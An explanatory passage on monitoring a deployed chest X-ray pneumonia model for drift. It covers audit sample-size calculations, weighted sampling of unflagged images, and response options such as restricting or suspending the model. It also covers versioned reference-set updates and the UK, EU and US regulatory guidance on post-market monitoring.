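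The *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* study suggests that reviewing flagged images often reveals a problem a radiographer can fix. The researchers took 898 past chest X-rays from one NHS trust, made embeddings with a public encoder called RAD-DINO, and reduced them to 27 principal components. They then measured each image's squared Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, so they did not test clustering. The method flagged 78 images, and the researchers judged that 90% of these had quality problems. In a breakdown of 66 images, they counted 43 with poor positioning, 16 with implants or other devices, and 12 with artefacts. They don't explain what happened to the remaining 12 flagged images.

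The number of flags means little, though, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of these same images' scores. A threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection. The researchers also don't report how common quality problems were among the unflagged images.

Recorded details can narrow down the cause, as can the equipment checks described earlier. Staff should look at many cases together, as the Mayo team learned from an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it kept failing to produce any output, staff needed a median of 44 minutes to draw an outline, compared with 19 minutes to correct an existing one. Each failure looked different when staff reported it, and Cook and colleagues did not find until the annual review that many of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner. The algorithm still worked on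 some scans from those machines, and the failures came from very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced.

### Decide how many images to label

The size of the audit depends on the fall in sensitivity that the hospital wants to detect. If p₀ is the expected sensitivity and p₁ is the lower value, the number of positive cases needed is about

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

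Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power). To tell 80% sensitivity from an expected 90%, the calculation is

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital has to label about 1,400 images to find 69 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other falls.

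| Expected sensitivity | Sensitivity after the fall | Positive cases | Images to label | Days at 200 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69 | about 1,400 | 7 |
| 80% | 60% | 29 | about 580 | 3 |
| 80% | 70% | 109 | about 2,200 | 11 |
| 80% | 75% | 419 | about 8,400 | 42 |

Detecting a fall in performance half as large takes roughly four times as many images. Auditing the new machine alone would take five times as many days, because that machine supplies only 40 images a day.

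The formula is approximate and slightly underestimates the number of cases needed. With 69 cases, the hospital would conclude that sensitivity had fallen if the model missed 12 or more. It would wrongly conclude this 4% of the time if sensitivity were still 90%, and would detect a fall to 80% only 75% of the time.

### Sample the images that nobody flagged

Labeling only the images that the monitor flagged, which staff are already looking at, can give a misleading estimate of the model's overall sensitivity because those images are unusual. If the model catches 50% of the pneumonias among flagged images and 80% among the rest, an audit of only the flagged images will put its sensitivity at 50%, even if they make up just 2% of the total.

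Labelling only the patients whom the model marked positive leaves out every case the model missed. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a simple audit of this kind for pneumothorax, which gives the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity.

The hospital can label different groups at different rates, provided it chooses at random within each group and then weights the results. Suppose it labels every marked image from one week, every unmarked image with a probability just below the threshold, and a random 200 of the others:

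| Group | Images | Labelled | Pneumonias found | Weight | Estimated pneumonias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positive | 189 | 189 | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Other unmarked images | 1,011 | 200 | 1 | 5.06 | 5 |

The weight is the number of images in the group divided by the number labelled. The staff labelled 589 images instead of 1,400 and estimated the sensitivity as 56 out of 71, or 79%. Without the weights, they would have calculated 56 out of 67, or 84%.

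The saving makes the estimate less precise. If the staff had found two pneumonias in the last group instead of one, the estimate would have dropped to 74%. They still can't skip that group, because a new machine may cause the model to score some pneumonias far below the threshold.

The hospital could also take its labels from radiologists' reports. In a larger audit that the Royal College of Radiologists outlines, software searches the reports for the condition, and an expert reviews cases where the report and the AI disagree. But nobody reviews the cases that both missed. Suppose 70 patients have pneumonia, the model misses 14 of them, and the radiologists also miss three of those 14. The hospital would count only 67 cases and estimate the model's sensitivity at 84% instead of 80%. The error will probably be larger if the radiologists saw the model's output before writing their reports.

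### Choose a response

The response should depend on what the sample shows and how far the problem extends:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model still performs acceptably | Log the alarm and its cause |
| The labels are not ready, or the sample is too small | Warn users and label more images |
| The model ranks patients well but marks too many or too few | Recalibrate it with the vendor |
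| The model fails on one machine or group of patients | Restrict it to the others |
| The model fails widely, or nobody can tell where it fails | Suspend it |

The Mayo team restricted its artery algorithm by changing the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, then developed a new model for the new scanners. In a hypothetical example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a department uses a tool that prioritises head scans but is not approved for children, and a child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report. The department keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

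Suspending the model can be less safe than leaving it running. If our pneumonia model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it still moves six of the ten daily pneumonia patients up the queue, while the other four wait behind patients it wrongly marked. Suspending it would return all ten to order of arrival, which would help four and delay six. A hospital that let a model clear X-rays without a radiologist would have much stronger grounds to suspend it before the labels arrived.

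Someone must have the authority to make these decisions. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, urged health systems to settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. At our hospital, the radiologist on duty could override a result, and the head of radiology could suspend or restore the model. Restoring it should require labelled images from after the repair.

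Between audits, the rate at which clinicians disagree with the model can provide a warning with little extra work. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a rise from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. A rise that large could easily happen by chance with 100 cases in each audit, but would be very unlikely to do so with 400.

A fall in disagreement with the AI can be a bad sign. In the FAMOS study, four readers at each of two NHS trusts accepted or rejected the output of commercial AI products in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed roughly level at one trust, but at the other the fitted rate rose from about 70% to about 83%. The readers may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The researchers couldn't tell which because this part of the study had no confirmed diagnoses.

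### Add new images to the reference set

If a change is permanent, the same alarm will keep going off until the hospital updates its reference set. The hospital should add the new images only if the change will last and the model works on them when checked against labels. It should leave out images from a flu outbreak, because the outbreak will end and adding them would make the next one harder to notice. It should also leave out images from a new machine if the model misses half the pneumonias in them.

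The Mayo team follows a similar rule, although it monitors imaging settings and patient characteristics instead of embeddings. It bases its normal ranges on the data used to develop each algorithm, and may widen them once the algorithm is reported to perform adequately on new settings or patients.

An automatic update can make a harmful shift look normal within weeks. Suppose a cluster contains 5,000 reference images with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and the new machine's images lie three standard deviations from the centroid. After 25 days, the hospital adds the machine's 1,000 images to the cluster. The centroid moves 0.5 towards them, and the cluster's standard deviation grows to 1.5. The new images are now (3 − 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations from the centroid, so the alarm stops even though the model still makes the same mistakes.

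The update also hides other faults. If a fault in an older machine moves its images 2.5 units in the same direction, they will now be 1.3 standard deviations from the centroid instead of 2.5. A separate baseline or cluster for the new machine would prevent this.

Every update should create a new version of the reference and leave the old one untouched. The record for each version should list the images, encoder, PCA, centroids and thresholds, the labelled evidence, and the name of the person who approved the update. If a later audit shows that the evidence was wrong, staff can return to the previous version the same day.

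Before switching to the updated reference set, the hospital should rerun its inserted-shift tests with it. The monitor should still react to the images from the old bedside unit, on which the model caught only half the cases. If it no longer does, the reference set has become too broad. Staff will also need new images to set the thresholds, because the old thresholds apply to the old clusters.

The hospital still needs to keep its original reference set unchanged, because ten small updates can each look reasonable but add up to a large change. If new images are far from the original set, the hospital needs a full audit, even if comparing them with the updated set raises no alarm.

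All this requires the hospital to keep its monitoring data. The platform in the FAMOS study deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the image and output data from one of their two trusts before they could analyse it. Our hospital waits weeks for its labels, so with a 30-day limit it could lose the embeddings before anyone knew which predictions were right. The embeddings are small enough to keep, since a year of them takes up about 300 megabytes at 1,024 numbers per image.

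### Learn from unfamiliar cases after deployment

A hospital can also use what it meets after deployment to improve the detector. In Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a method presented at the MICCAI conference in 2025, the detector learns what unfamiliar images look like in the place where it works. It does so without labels from people:

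1. Start with a detector fitted only to familiar images. It scores a new image by its average Mahalanobis distance to its two nearest neighbours, added up over four layers of a network.
2. Collect a batch of new images and let the current detector label each one as familiar or unfamiliar.
3. Refit the detector with these labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

After the first batch, the detector has only a few unfamiliar examples, so it mostly relies on a simple score:

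s = σ_in − λσ_out

σ_in is the distance from the familiar images, and σ_out is the distance from the unfamiliar ones found so far. An image therefore scores high if it is far from the familiar images and close to the unfamiliar ones. The weight λ is small when there are too few unfamiliar images to estimate their spread reliably. As more accumulate, the method shifts weight to an ordinary classifier, which gets a third of the weight after 100 unfamiliar images and all of it after 300.

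The researchers simulated deployment with five or ten batches of 50 or 100 images, with 10% or 20% of the images unfamiliar. In the chest X-ray test, familiar images were healthy and unfamiliar ones showed disease. The unfamiliar images showed other body parts in the finger X-ray test and severe diabetic eye disease in the retinal photograph test. The table gives the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly, averaged over the deployment.

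| Images | New method | Best rival | Mahalanobis detector that never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 34.9% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Finger X-rays | 37.5% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| Retinal photographs | 61.9% | 57.8% | 71.4% |

The new method had the lowest average error, 44.8%, compared with 50.4% for the next-best method, but it did not have the lowest error on retinal photographs. Some of its advantage over the fixed detector may come from its better starting score.

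Updating the detector is risky for our hospital because any images from a harmful shift that it accepts as familiar will help define what is familiar in the next round. The detector also labels about 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar. These errors matter little when 20% of a batch is unfamiliar. But if only 1% of our 200 daily images are unfamiliar, the detector will wrongly label about ten ordinary images a day and correctly identify at most two unfamiliar ones. Doorenbos and colleagues did not test shares below 10%.

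Our hospital's radiographer already checks flagged images, so the hospital could use those judgements instead of the detector's labels. It would still need to check some of the unflagged images, for the same reason as in an audit.

### What guidance and regulators ask for

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out four steps for UK departments:

1. List every AI device in use, with its software version and installation dates.
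2. Decide what to monitor: whether people use the tool as intended, whether it processes all the right images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.
3. Collect data by auditing outputs against a reliable standard, tracking disagreement between clinicians and the AI, and comparing scanners and image-processing software.
4. Act on problems through the vendor, the hospital's incident system and the regulator.

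The college recommends naming one person who is responsible for all of this work. It also wants departments to watch for changes in patient demographics, referral routes and disease prevalence, which is close to asking for input monitoring. But this is professional guidance, and it does not prescribe embeddings or any other method.

UK law is narrower. Hospitals must keep a list of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, which includes X-rays and CT. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system that covers a device's performance throughout its life and is proportionate to its risk. An NHS safety standard requires hospitals to make sure the manufacturer has such a system, so our hospital could ask its vendor how it checks for data drift. Staff should tell the medicines and devices regulator about any event that caused or nearly caused an injury, or affected a patient's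 diagnosis or treatment. This would include a delay in treating a pneumonia patient because of the model.

In the EU, Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation likewise requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system suited to the device's risk.

The FDA has yet to finalise its main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency published a draft in January 2025 and has made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the guidance encourages developers to monitor their devices after sale for problems such as drift. The FDA and the Canadian and UK regulators issued principles in 2021 that also cover performance monitoring, but ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* notes that these are not legally binding.

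In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked for practical ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, and asked what should trigger a closer evaluation. It said the document was neither draft nor final guidance and set no regulatory expectations. The American Hospital Association responded by asking the FDA to focus oversight on higher-risk devices. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the association also wants the agency to address the shortage of resources, particularly in rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients.

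Some of that work may become a shared national effort. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse about a year of data and publish the results on public dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards will not be available soon. Meanwhile, ECRI is asking hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, and it shares its findings with whoever submitted the report.
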